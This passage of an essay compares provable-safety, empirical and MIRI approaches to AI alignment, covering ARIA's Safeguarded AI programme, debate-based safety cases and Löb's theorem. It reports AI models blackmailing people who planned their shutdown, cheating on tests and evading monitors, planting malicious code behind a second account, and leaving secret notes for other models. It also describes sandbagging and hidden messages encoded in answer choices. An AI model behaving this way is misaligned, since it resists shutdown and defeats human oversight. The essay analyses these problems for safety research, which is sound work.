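Nobody can verify the network, so the engineers put a gate between it and the battery. The gate adds each order to the current reading. If the total is above 995, it replaces the order with one that brings the total down to 995. The proof then takes one line, because a total of at most 995 plus an error of at most 5 is at most 1,000, whatever the network orders. An overload therefore requires a minute with an error larger than 5. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the yearly chance of an overload is at most 525,600 divided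 by a billion, or about 0.00053. That is within the limit, so the verifier can issue a certificate.

On the scales above, the world model is level 3 if experts have audited it, the specification is level 3 and the verifier is level 10. The certificate doesn't show that the network does its job well, because a gate that never let the battery charge would also get one.

The engineers may also have left something out of their model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this case. If a system is provably safe relative to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then the system is safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million per minute, this lower bound is only about 59 per cent over a year. To keep the total risk within 1 in 1,000, ε has to be below about 9 in 10 billion, or about one model failure in 2,100 years.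 Evidence about batteries has to establish that figure, because a proof can't.

Real errors in a model often persist, too. As the battery ages, its safe limit might drop to 900 kWh, and the model would then be wrong every minute. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if the model's predictions start to fail. Here the monitor could check for unexpected heat, and the backup could disconnect the battery. A self-driving car or a landing aircraft would need a more elaborate backup.

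They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period and shutting it down unless it passes again. Shorter periods reduce the total risk if each renewal includes an inspection that would catch the ageing battery. Without such an inspection, the risks from twelve one-month certificates add up to the same total as for a year-long certificate.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that follows the same approach. Its first director was David "davidad" Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as running energy networks or clinical trials, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through "gatekeepers" that block anything they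 cannot verify.

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this would require, but cancelled the plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA instead spent the money on open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

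Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new direction in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA also dropped the next round of demonstrations on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. If anyone can use such AI without a gatekeeper, even a successfully demonstrated gatekeeper protects only the people who choose to adopt it.

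Applications now focus on cybersecurity. Programs are easier to describe exactly than power grids, and there is a good precedent in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It built formally verified components, including the core of an operating system. These withstood sustained attack by security experts on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. Verifying large systems used to take too much human effort, and ARIA hopes that AI will change this. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In the latest call for proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asks teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will attack each finished system, a sensible precaution in case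 the assumptions are wrong.

ARIA stopped the machine-learning work because other people's models had improved so quickly, so the change of course is not evidence that the original design would have failed. But it leaves the boldest claim, that a gatekeeper could let a powerful AI safely run something like an energy grid, without the demonstration that was meant to support it. ARIA let the projects already under way on physical systems finish and still hopes to return to that field later.

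### Dalrymple's change of view

Dalrymple has become an adviser to the programme and has changed his mind about its purpose. In the podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening*, from The Cognitive Revolution, he says that all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that researchers would develop a safe way to use AI, and that international coordination would then make everyone with enough computing power follow it. "I don't think that's feasible anymore", he says. He points to China's effort to make its own advanced chips, which he thinks has made a joint slowdown a bad deal for the countries involved.

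Dalrymple still thinks the method is technically possible. In his view, people could keep a superintelligence in a container that it could not escape for at least another 20 or 30 years, and give it only problems that have exactly one right answer. If several answers meet the specification, an untrusted AI can choose among them to send a hidden message, even if it has to prove that its answer is valid. For example, if 1,024 designs for a face mask meet the specification equally well, the choice of one can carry ten bits. Dalrymple would therefore add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as choosing the smoothest possible shape, until only one design is left, and have the AI prove that no other design qualifies.

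He estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. If this personal guess is roughly right, it helps explain why the method needs coordination. A country that used superintelligence only in this way would give up using it in around nine-tenths of the economy, and would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

Dalrymple has also become much less afraid of AI systems. He had once assumed that very intelligent machines would be wise. AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed its predecessor at Go without learning from any human games, persuaded him that a machine could acquire dangerous abilities without any human values. Language models have now largely returned him to his earlier view. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a written dialogue with Alfour, he argues that the most efficient way to make a capable AI involves having it learn nearly all human concepts,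 including goodness, and make them more coherent. He says this makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

Gabriel Alfour, the other participant, denies that people or language models have discovered such a general concept of goodness. He finds that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how they are asked, and that they regularly try to deceive their users. Dalrymple agrees about the deception, and says that models do not yet reliably act on the concept he thinks they have learned. He also acknowledges that he regained his confidence by talking to language models, and that this should make some people very suspicious. In the podcast he cites published evidence that good traits tend to occur together in a model, as do bad ones, but he calls it less significant than his own "non empirical vibes". This gives other people little reason to share his confidence.

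In the podcast, davidad puts the risk of catastrophe below 5 per cent. *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, his written dialogue with tutor vals, gives a figure of 5 to 8 per cent, which he calls unacceptable. He says in the podcast that if humanity were better coordinated, it should pause for about 12 years to bring the risk down to about 2 per cent. Even 5 per cent is 50 times the yearly risk that the village accepted for its battery. His new view gives a reason to expect things to go well without guarantees, but it doesn't replace them.

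Dalrymple now sees proofs mainly as tools for AI systems that are already aligned. He expects some AI to go rogue whatever anyone does, and hopes that a coalition of well-behaved systems will contain it. The members could prove to one another that their software is safe and supply everyone with verified operating systems. If 20 systems each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against the others on a given day, he says, a majority would never do so. This fails if the systems share a flaw, as does the proposal to run many AI systems with different goals, so he wants members with different instructions and from different developers.

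### Finding proofs and writing specifications

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were getting AI to write code that meets a specification and getting it to prove that the code does so. The best automatic prover at the time could prove 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a large library of mathematics, all of which people had already proved. Omohundro later wrote in an online comment about waiting for language models to become good at proving theorems.

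AI systems can now solve major open problems with proofs that software can check. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof that Lean, a widely used proof checker, had verified. In November, Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that an AI system had settled that conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, also with a Lean-checked proof. These successes strongly support the plan's central idea, because people did not need to trust the AI systems or follow their reasoning to know that the proofs were valid.

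Proofs about software are usually less deep than proofs of famous theorems, but much longer and full of special cases. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could produce a program and a proof from a formal specification on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44 per cent in the more common language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Those figures are a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

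Moderate success rates also matter less here than elsewhere, because the checker rejects every failed attempt. If each attempt had an independent 27 per cent chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once 99 per cent of the time. In practice, failures probably cluster on the hardest tasks, so repetition helps less than this suggests. And as the results on undecidability and NP-completeness show, some programs and large networks may have no proof that anyone could find. But for software designed with proof in mind, finding the proof is quickly ceasing to be the main obstacle.

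The remaining obstacle is deciding what to prove, and from which assumptions. A mathematical conjecture has an exact statement that experts have examined for years, while new software usually starts from a rough idea of what its users want. Suppose someone asks an AI for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the items in the input. ARIA observes that it is much harder for an AI to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a proof checker doesn't make a gap in the specification any harder to exploit, and having a proof may make people less likely to look for one.

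Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and is funding tools that help people write and audit them. Writing and auditing them is manageable for a firewall or a battery. For questions about the wider world, such as whether the chance of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1 per cent, Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists using AI to help audit a formal model of humanity's scientific knowledge. The programme has so far paid mostly for the theory behind such models, and Dalrymple expects the first useful tools at the end of 2027.

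Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by proposing them, criticising them, and finding cases in which two candidates give different verdicts. But nobody can write a 300-line program that checks whether a specification matches what people want. An AI too untrustworthy to run without a proof could deliberately leave a gap in the specification, and people would have to notice it themselves. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can contribute to the programme still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and considers it an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

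## The case for relying on evidence instead of proof

Some alignment researchers test AI systems, find where the systems misbehave, change the training and test again. They don't plan to wait for proofs, or for specifications worth proving that a system meets, and they expect each generation of models to help them align the next. They agree that alignment is unsolved but think ordinary empirical work could solve it.

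### Finding and fixing failures

Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, was getting nervous in early 2025. Developers had begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and the resulting models lied, cheated on programming tests, and were mostly willing to blackmail people who planned to shut them down. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike says events soon proved him too pessimistic.

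Anthropic tracks such behaviour through automated audits, in which one AI model puts the model under test into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges what it does. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Leike credits simple changes. For example, Anthropic added some training examples and prompts to stop models from acting against people, as in the blackmail cases, and the behaviour fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, partly because models sometimes suspect they are being tested. He also says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what today's models write, an advantage they will lose when models become superhuman.

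Under Leike's plan, people only have to build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Leike argues that if people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, such a model can too. In 2022 he thought the model could be quite limited, with no internet access, no long-term memory and no need to run arbitrary code. By 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and running standard experiments largely by itself, so developers have already given up some of the safety those limits would have provided.

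The plan also depends on people being able to check research they did not do. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argues that checking work is generally easier than producing it. He gives the example of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77 per cent of the decisions. That is only 14.5 percentage points more than if each committee had picked a quarter of the papers at random, which is roughly the share the conference accepts.

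Leike concedes that checking becomes harder when the author wants to deceive. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss it. According to a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make separate mistakes, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Many of these mistakes would be in small judgements, such as which results to plot, that nobody would think to check.

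Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, is more worried than Leike about what comes next. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he says developers now notice bad behaviour, trace it to the training tasks that rewarded it, and change those tasks. He expects this to stop working once models understand their own situation very well and do work that people can't follow. By then, developers might have handed safety research to AI systems that do it carefully and make each new generation more aligned than the last. Greenblatt finds this plausible, but doesn't think developers are clearly on track for it. Even if they were, the small risk from each generation of models would add up over many generations unless it kept falling.

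*No, alignment isn't solved* (Transformer, 2026) reports that Greenblatt has written that people could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent, given political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety work. This is his personal forecast for a world that meets both conditions, not his estimate for the present course. Alignment researchers can't bring about either condition by themselves.

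In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about the future. In September 2026, as the company's head of alignment science, he wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

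### Why they do not ask for proof

Someone who says that superintelligence needs a proof may mean that building it without one would be irresponsible, or that doing so would almost certainly end in disaster. Greenblatt's estimate of a 7 per cent risk of catastrophe contradicts only the second claim, since taking a risk that large may well be irresponsible. Leike wrote in 2022 that developers always have to show that a new system is sufficiently aligned, and can't assume it is because earlier systems were, but he wants them to show this with evidence.

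Experience with other technologies favours relying on evidence. No complex technology in wide use became safe because somebody proved the whole of it safe. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke apart in the air. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked, which pointed to fatigue as the cause. Designers of later jets took fatigue into account. Mathematics was essential to this work, but engineers learned which calculations they needed partly by studying failures.

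A more practical reason to rely on evidence is that nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is aligned. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), Leike describes a once-and-for-all solution that would end with a proof of the theorem "this system is fully aligned". Stating that theorem would require an exact theory of alignment and a fair process for finding out what people value. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, the statement would fill at least 175 gigabytes and have to cover around 10^10,000 possible inputs. People's values are also too fuzzy to write down exactly, so any specification of them would probably be another neural network, with faults of its own.

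AI has become far better at finding proofs since 2022, but this does not supply the missing theory or the specification. Leike hopes that automated researchers will eventually provide them. Until then, he wants alignment to stay ahead of AI capabilities, one generation at a time. When he set out this plan, he said he didn't know whether it was possible either.

### How a safety case works

Developers who have no proof still need a way to decide whether their evidence is good enough. A safety case shows how the evidence bears on safety, which a list of favourable test results doesn't do. It starts from a top claim about one system in one use and breaks it into smaller and smaller claims, until each rests on evidence such as a test, a calculation or a proof. Its writers also state their assumptions and list possible "defeaters", claims that would undermine the evidence if true.

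Suppose the company with the invoice agent has no payment gate. Its top claim is that over the coming year, the agent will pay out at most £25,000 without approval. The next level might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay out more than £5,000 a day | The bank refused a test payment above this limit | The agent gets access to a second account |
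| Staff will discover any unapproved payment within five days, counting the day of payment | In a trial, an accountant found all 40 unapproved payments that colleagues had planted | The agent alters the record of approvals |
| Staff will then switch the agent off at once, for good | Staff have rehearsed this twice | Nobody with the authority to do it is at work |

If all three sub-claims are true, the top claim follows, because five days at £5,000 a day come to £25,000. The argument works even if the agent is trying to steal. A critic can also see where to attack it. For example, if the agent could alter the record of approvals, the second sub-claim would fail, so the company should move the record to a computer the agent can't reach.

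This kind of case depends on safeguards that the system can't get past. For weaker systems, developers can instead argue that the system can't cause serious harm. Once a system can cause serious harm and get past its safeguards, developers have to argue that it won't try. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the first detailed outline of such an argument.

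*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for borrowing the name from safety-critical industries without much of the practice. Those industries use safety cases to deal with hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to use them after development, to justify releasing the system. A case written that late can easily become a search for reasons to go ahead. This criticism applies less to the outline by Buhl and colleagues than to most, because their argument determines how developers would train the system and continues to apply while it is in use.

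### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks to answer, and it sends back a paper after about 12 hours. Staff then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues look most closely at the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by basing a paper on faked data.

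Staff can't reliably reward good papers if they can't tell which papers are good. Debate is meant to solve this by having a second AI system criticise the first. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into sub-claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. They then break down one of the sub-claims in the same way, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. In practice, a model that imitates human judges would do most of the judging. If every claim splits into ten and this takes six rounds, a person who checked everything would have to judge a million simple claims, while a debate leads to just one of them. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which can show who is the better player even though it includes only a tiny fraction of the possible moves.

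The rewards are meant to make honesty, by which Buhl and colleagues mean giving correct answers, the best strategy for both sides. In earlier forms of debate, a dishonest debater could at least force a draw by presenting an argument whose flaw neither side had enough computing power to find. Using probabilities might avoid this. Suppose a false answer rests on 100 sub-claims, one of them false, and the estimator can't tell which. If it gives each a 99 per cent chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is only 37 per cent, so it can doubt the answer without finding the flaw.

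But if it had given 99.9 per cent for each, the result would have been 90 per cent. Buhl and colleagues have to assume that such small differences don't usually change the outcome, an assumption they call stability. For questions where this assumption fails, their method gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

What they hope to establish is a guarantee in the limit of ideal training, or "asymptotic guarantee". Suppose training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by playing differently. Then, if the other assumptions hold, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′. The complete safety case has four main claims:

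1. Training has brought the debaters close to such an equilibrium.
2. Near the equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't do unacceptable harm.

Mathematics can support only part of the argument for debate. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that debaters with realistic computing power could reach an equilibrium, and another that debate then gives nearly the same answers as a full check of every simple claim. Whether a particular training run reached that equilibrium is an empirical question. Rewards that have stopped rising are weak evidence that it did, because a model might deliberately avoid trying a good strategy so that training never reinforces it. One possible test is to train one debater further against a fixed opponent. If the opponent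 starts losing badly, the original training missed a better strategy. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out such deliberate avoidance, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap.

The second claim depends on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates, but shared biases won't. Researchers can test judges on mathematical questions with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may still misjudge research plans. Some good research decisions come from long experience and are hard to defend step by step. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim would not notice.

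To support the third claim, the company would keep using debate to check everything the agent does, and would retrain it frequently. The fourth claim assumes that sabotage takes many steps. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, and sabotage needs at least 50 bad ones. If the error rate is at most 0.1 per cent in every run, the agent can take at most ten bad actions per run. An average of 0.1 per cent over 1,000 runs would not be enough, because it would allow one run in which every action was bad. Buhl and colleagues add another safeguard. A specially trained copy of the model debates the finished paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps catch flaws that the copy occasionally misses, but not those it always misses.

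All of this assumes that no single decision can do great damage. Buhl and colleagues bound the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned agent, by an amount proportional to ρk√T + ρε′T, where T is the number of decisions, k is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause. The first term covers errors that retraining corrects, and the second covers errors that it never removes. If one decision could cause a catastrophe, ρ makes the bound too large to be useful. They accept that this is probably true of the most dangerous superhuman systems.

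They also say that nobody could yet make a strong safety case of this kind, even for the research agent. In the experiments they cite, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when debaters and judges had much the same information. They hope that a closely confined early system could do alignment research that helps people deal with more dangerous ones, which is essentially Leike's plan.

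### Failures that people can survive

The Comet's failures killed everyone on board, but others could still find the cause and build better aeroplanes. If a misaligned superintelligence took control, nobody could retrain it and try again. Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but only on the faults those systems show. A model that would seize power only if it was sure of success might show no faults while it was weak.

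Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough, replies that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right. Transformer reports that he doesn't expect any new model to gain enough of a lead to overpower everyone else, since new models are very expensive, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. On this view, a fault will cause trouble in a weaker system before it can cause a catastrophe in a stronger one. Researchers can also study misalignment without waiting for accidents, by using "model organisms", set-ups in which they deliberately bring it out in real models and test remedies.

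Recent models have had many real failures. In the interview, Greenblatt describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the person running the project objected, the model created a second account to vouch for the first. In another case, OpenAI's models broke into a package manager, a tool for distributing software, and used it to leave one another secret notes that helped them in evaluations. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. People survived all these failures and can learn from them, although nobody at OpenAI noticed the notes for a month.

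Whether the fixes remove the underlying fault is less certain. Suppose a model cheats on 1,000 training tasks and monitors catch it 950 times. Developers penalise those cases, but the other 50 still earn a reward. The model may learn not to cheat, or to cheat only where the monitors won't catch it. Developers would see the cheating stop either way. Greenblatt has expected since early 2025 that misbehaviour would become rarer but more serious. He says this has roughly happened, apart from a recent rise in frequency that surprised him.

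Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that such pessimism is hard to refute if good test results count as bad news. Greenblatt replied that good results are still good news, and that bad ones would worry him more. Developers could also partly distinguish a model that has learned not to cheat from one that has learned to evade its monitors by keeping one monitor out of training. The first model should score just as well on that monitor, while the second might not. But this works only for cheating that some available monitor can recognise, and superhuman systems may cheat in ways that none can detect.

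Developers may also have too little time to fix faults. Greenblatt expects AI to be able to do all AI research by around 2031, and thinks it could then make four or five years of progress in one. If developers need three months to find a fault, fix it and check the fix, they would get four attempts in that year, instead of the 16 to 20 they would get if the same progress took four or five years. AI could speed up the repairs as well, and Leike argued in 2022 that developers could shift computing power from improving their models to aligning them. Companies in a close race might be reluctant to do so. Greenblatt can imagine developers handing safety research to careful, well-meaning AI systems, which then report that they can't align their successors in time and need political help. International coordination, the first condition of his 7 per cent estimate, could give them more time.

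## What MIRI asks for, and why it does not ask for proof

MIRI is far more pessimistic than Leike or Greenblatt. Its leaders think people are so far from being able to align a superintelligence that building one now would almost certainly kill everyone. But they have rejected in print the idea that AI development should wait for a mathematical proof of safety. People often assume that MIRI wants this, which is an understandable mistake, since Tegmark and Omohundro do want such proofs and MIRI spent years on the mathematics of agents that prove theorems.

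### How low the bar is

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his longtime colleague at MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of the book's website called *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, they answer "No." They think a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof relies on a description of the world that may be wrong. Computer memory, for example, can change in ways that a proof about its circuits rules out. Even if such a proof were possible, they doubt it would be worth what it would take to get, and they approve of society taking justified risks.

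Yudkowsky set out his own standard in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He would accept a powerful AGI that completed one enormous feat of engineering, provided it had "a less than fifty percent [chance] of killing more than one billion people", and he adds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He does not ask for "provable" alignment, an AI that shares exact human values, or certainty that it won't kill everyone.

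The task he has in mind is to stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. To show how powerful the AGI would have to be, he uses the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he says he doesn't advocate this. A weak AI might well be safe, but it wouldn't stop a reckless developer from building a dangerous AGI six months later.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team seems to apply a much stricter standard. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. The two standards are compatible because the alternatives differ. The looser one is for a situation in which someone else's AI is about to kill everyone, so a 49 per cent chance of losing a billion people would be a great improvement. The stricter one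 is for a situation in which governments can stop everyone from building superintelligence, which would be much better than accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

Yudkowsky does ask for "justifiable cause to believe" that a useful AGI will not kill literally everyone. This is a guarantee only in the weak sense of a reasoned judgement, and it concerns one narrow property.

### Why MIRI expects failure

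Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a car. They are not asking the driver to pull over because the seat belts are faulty. They think the car is heading for a cliff. Their argument, which *AGI Ruin* sets out at greater length, is roughly this:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI won't automatically care about people.
2. Developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they choose. Training produces drives that are only loosely related to what they wanted.
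3. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources, to hide its intentions until it is sure of winning, and to remove people who might interfere.
4. People can't find the right method by trial and error, because the first failure at a dangerous level of ability would be the last.

Leike and Greenblatt are more hopeful about steps 2 and 4. Leike's audits suggest that developers can already steer their models fairly well. Yudkowsky would reply that good behaviour has to carry over from systems too weak to take control to systems strong enough to do so, and that some faults will appear only in the stronger systems.

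If the four steps are right, failure is the expected outcome, and no proof is needed to see that people should stop. A proof would matter to someone who wanted to reduce a risk of 1 in 1,000 to zero, but MIRI and other researchers disagree over whether the risk is closer to 95 per cent or 5 per cent. Greenblatt's forecast of 7 per cent, for a world with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, would easily meet Yudkowsky's 2022 threshold, so the two disagree mainly about how likely disaster is. The objection that no technology comes with a proof of safety therefore does not address MIRI's argument, though good evidence that the risk was only 7 per cent would answer much of it.

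Yudkowsky also thinks that a developer who could get the risk of killing everyone clearly below certainty could probably get it under 5 per cent with slightly more effort. In most engineering, by contrast, the first improvements are usually the easiest. His claim might be true if one missing insight accounted for most of the danger, but the essay gives little argument for it.

None of this makes alignment impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He compares such ideas to a change in how the units of a neural network respond to their inputs. For decades, most networks used a complicated S-shaped curve, which made networks with many layers hard to train. A simpler function, max(*x*, 0), worked much better.

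### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI worked on proofs partly because small risks accumulate when an AI repeatedly rewrites itself. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the AI's goals. After 10,000 rewrites, the chance that the goals are still intact is about 1 in 22,000. Testing each new version on sample problems would leave some risk of this kind with every rewrite. If the AI instead proves that each rewrite is safe, the remaining risk is mostly that the proofs start from false assumptions. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, it stays 1 per cent however many rewrites follow.

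In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) used this reasoning to explain their interest in "something-like-proof", and said they were not seeking a feeling of absolute safety. They applied the reasoning only to changes inside a computer chip, which is an unusually predictable environment. They then asked how an agent could approve a successor that makes decisions the same way it does, and found that the obvious method fails.

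Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving, in some formal system T, that doing so is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster version of itself that follows the same rule. The agent can't list everything its successor will do, because it wants the successor to find proofs that it couldn't find itself. But it knows the successor will open a valve only if T proves that doing so is safe, so to approve the successor, it needs to show that whatever T proves safe really is safe.

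A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. Let S be the statement "opening valve 7 is safe", and suppose that T can prove the statement of trust "if T proves S, then S is true". Then:

1. By the technique Gödel used, one can write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then S is true".
2. Suppose T proves L. T can also prove that it has proved L, because it can check the proof. Combining the two, T proves S.
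3. By the statement of trust, S is then true. So if T proves L, S is true.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is L itself. All of this reasoning can take place within T, so T proves L.
5. By step 2, T therefore proves S.

T has now proved that valve 7 is safe without using any facts about it. If T could prove the statement of trust for every valve, it would prove every valve safe, including any that would blow up the plant. A reliable system can therefore prove such a statement only where, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, "it already knows the answer". The agent can vouch for the successor's decisions about valves the agent has already checked, but it has little need for a successor to make those decisions.

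The problem also affects some logics that economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if the agents can form sentences like L. It proposes two logics that avoid this.

Several approaches partly avoid the obstacle for successors. The agent can vouch for a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting the parts of its code it may rewrite. An agent could also trust its successors without any reason, but this leads to a different failure. If it has to press a button at some point, it can leave the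 job each day to tomorrow's version, which it trusts to get it done, so the button never gets pressed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the procrastination paradox, and describes a good theory of trust as a narrow path between the two problems.

Löb's theorem still allows proofs about particular features of a successor. The first agent could prove that a new version leaves a safety valve's controller untouched, just as the makers of a self-improving chess program could prove that it will only play legal moves. Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle altogether. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing this, and sketches some basic results about when agents that maximise expected value would keep their properties over time.

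### Logical induction

Probabilities raise their own difficulty, because standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Someone who knows the definition of pi would have to be certain of every digit, even those that no computer could ever reach. In practice, people say that such a digit has a one in ten chance of being a 7, which seems sensible even though the digit is already fixed.

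In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues worked out one way to make such judgements precise. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price serves as the reasoner's probability. Traders can follow any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss.

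For example, suppose the market charges 30 cents for a share in "this digit of pi is a 7" for each of a long series of distant digits. If about one in ten of them is a 7, a trader who sells these shares pays out 10 cents a share on average, and so could go on making 20 cents a share forever. To prevent this, the price has to move towards 10 cents. If someone found a fast way to predict the digits, another trader could exploit that, and the prices would have to reflect the new pattern.

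Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. *New paper* (2016), MIRI's announcement of the result, describes the program as inefficient, but the program learns to give provable conjectures high probabilities long before anyone could produce the proofs. It can also trust its own later beliefs without paradox. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of 90 per cent, it can already give it about that probability now. Löb's theorem prevents a system that accepts only proofs from relying on its future conclusions in this way.

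This was a considerable theoretical advance, but it offers no assurance about any actual AI system. The results describe what happens in the long run, and the program is much too slow to use. It also has beliefs but no goals, so it doesn't show how an agent could pass on its aims to a successor. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a first step towards a theory of agents that must reason about themselves in limited time.

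Rob Bensinger of MIRI lists logical induction among several results that other researchers told MIRI they had not expected to be achievable even in principle. Another result on his list uses Löb's theorem to show how two programs can cooperate in a game where each gains by betraying the other. Both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, and each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both do cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Their shared proof system can prove that if it proves that both cooperate, then they do, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they cooperate.

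Bensinger thinks people often take Gödel's theorems to rule out more than they do. The arguments that undecidability makes alignment impossible have the same fault. But his point is only mildly encouraging about alignment, since these successes concern idealised mathematical agents.

### Research to remove confusion

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, explains the purpose of this work in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). He says MIRI wanted to clear up confusions about ideas such as "alignment" and "optimisation", so that future developers could see the problem properly. Soares calls this "deconfusion", and describes it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Solving MIRI's research problems was not meant to show directly how to build aligned AGI.

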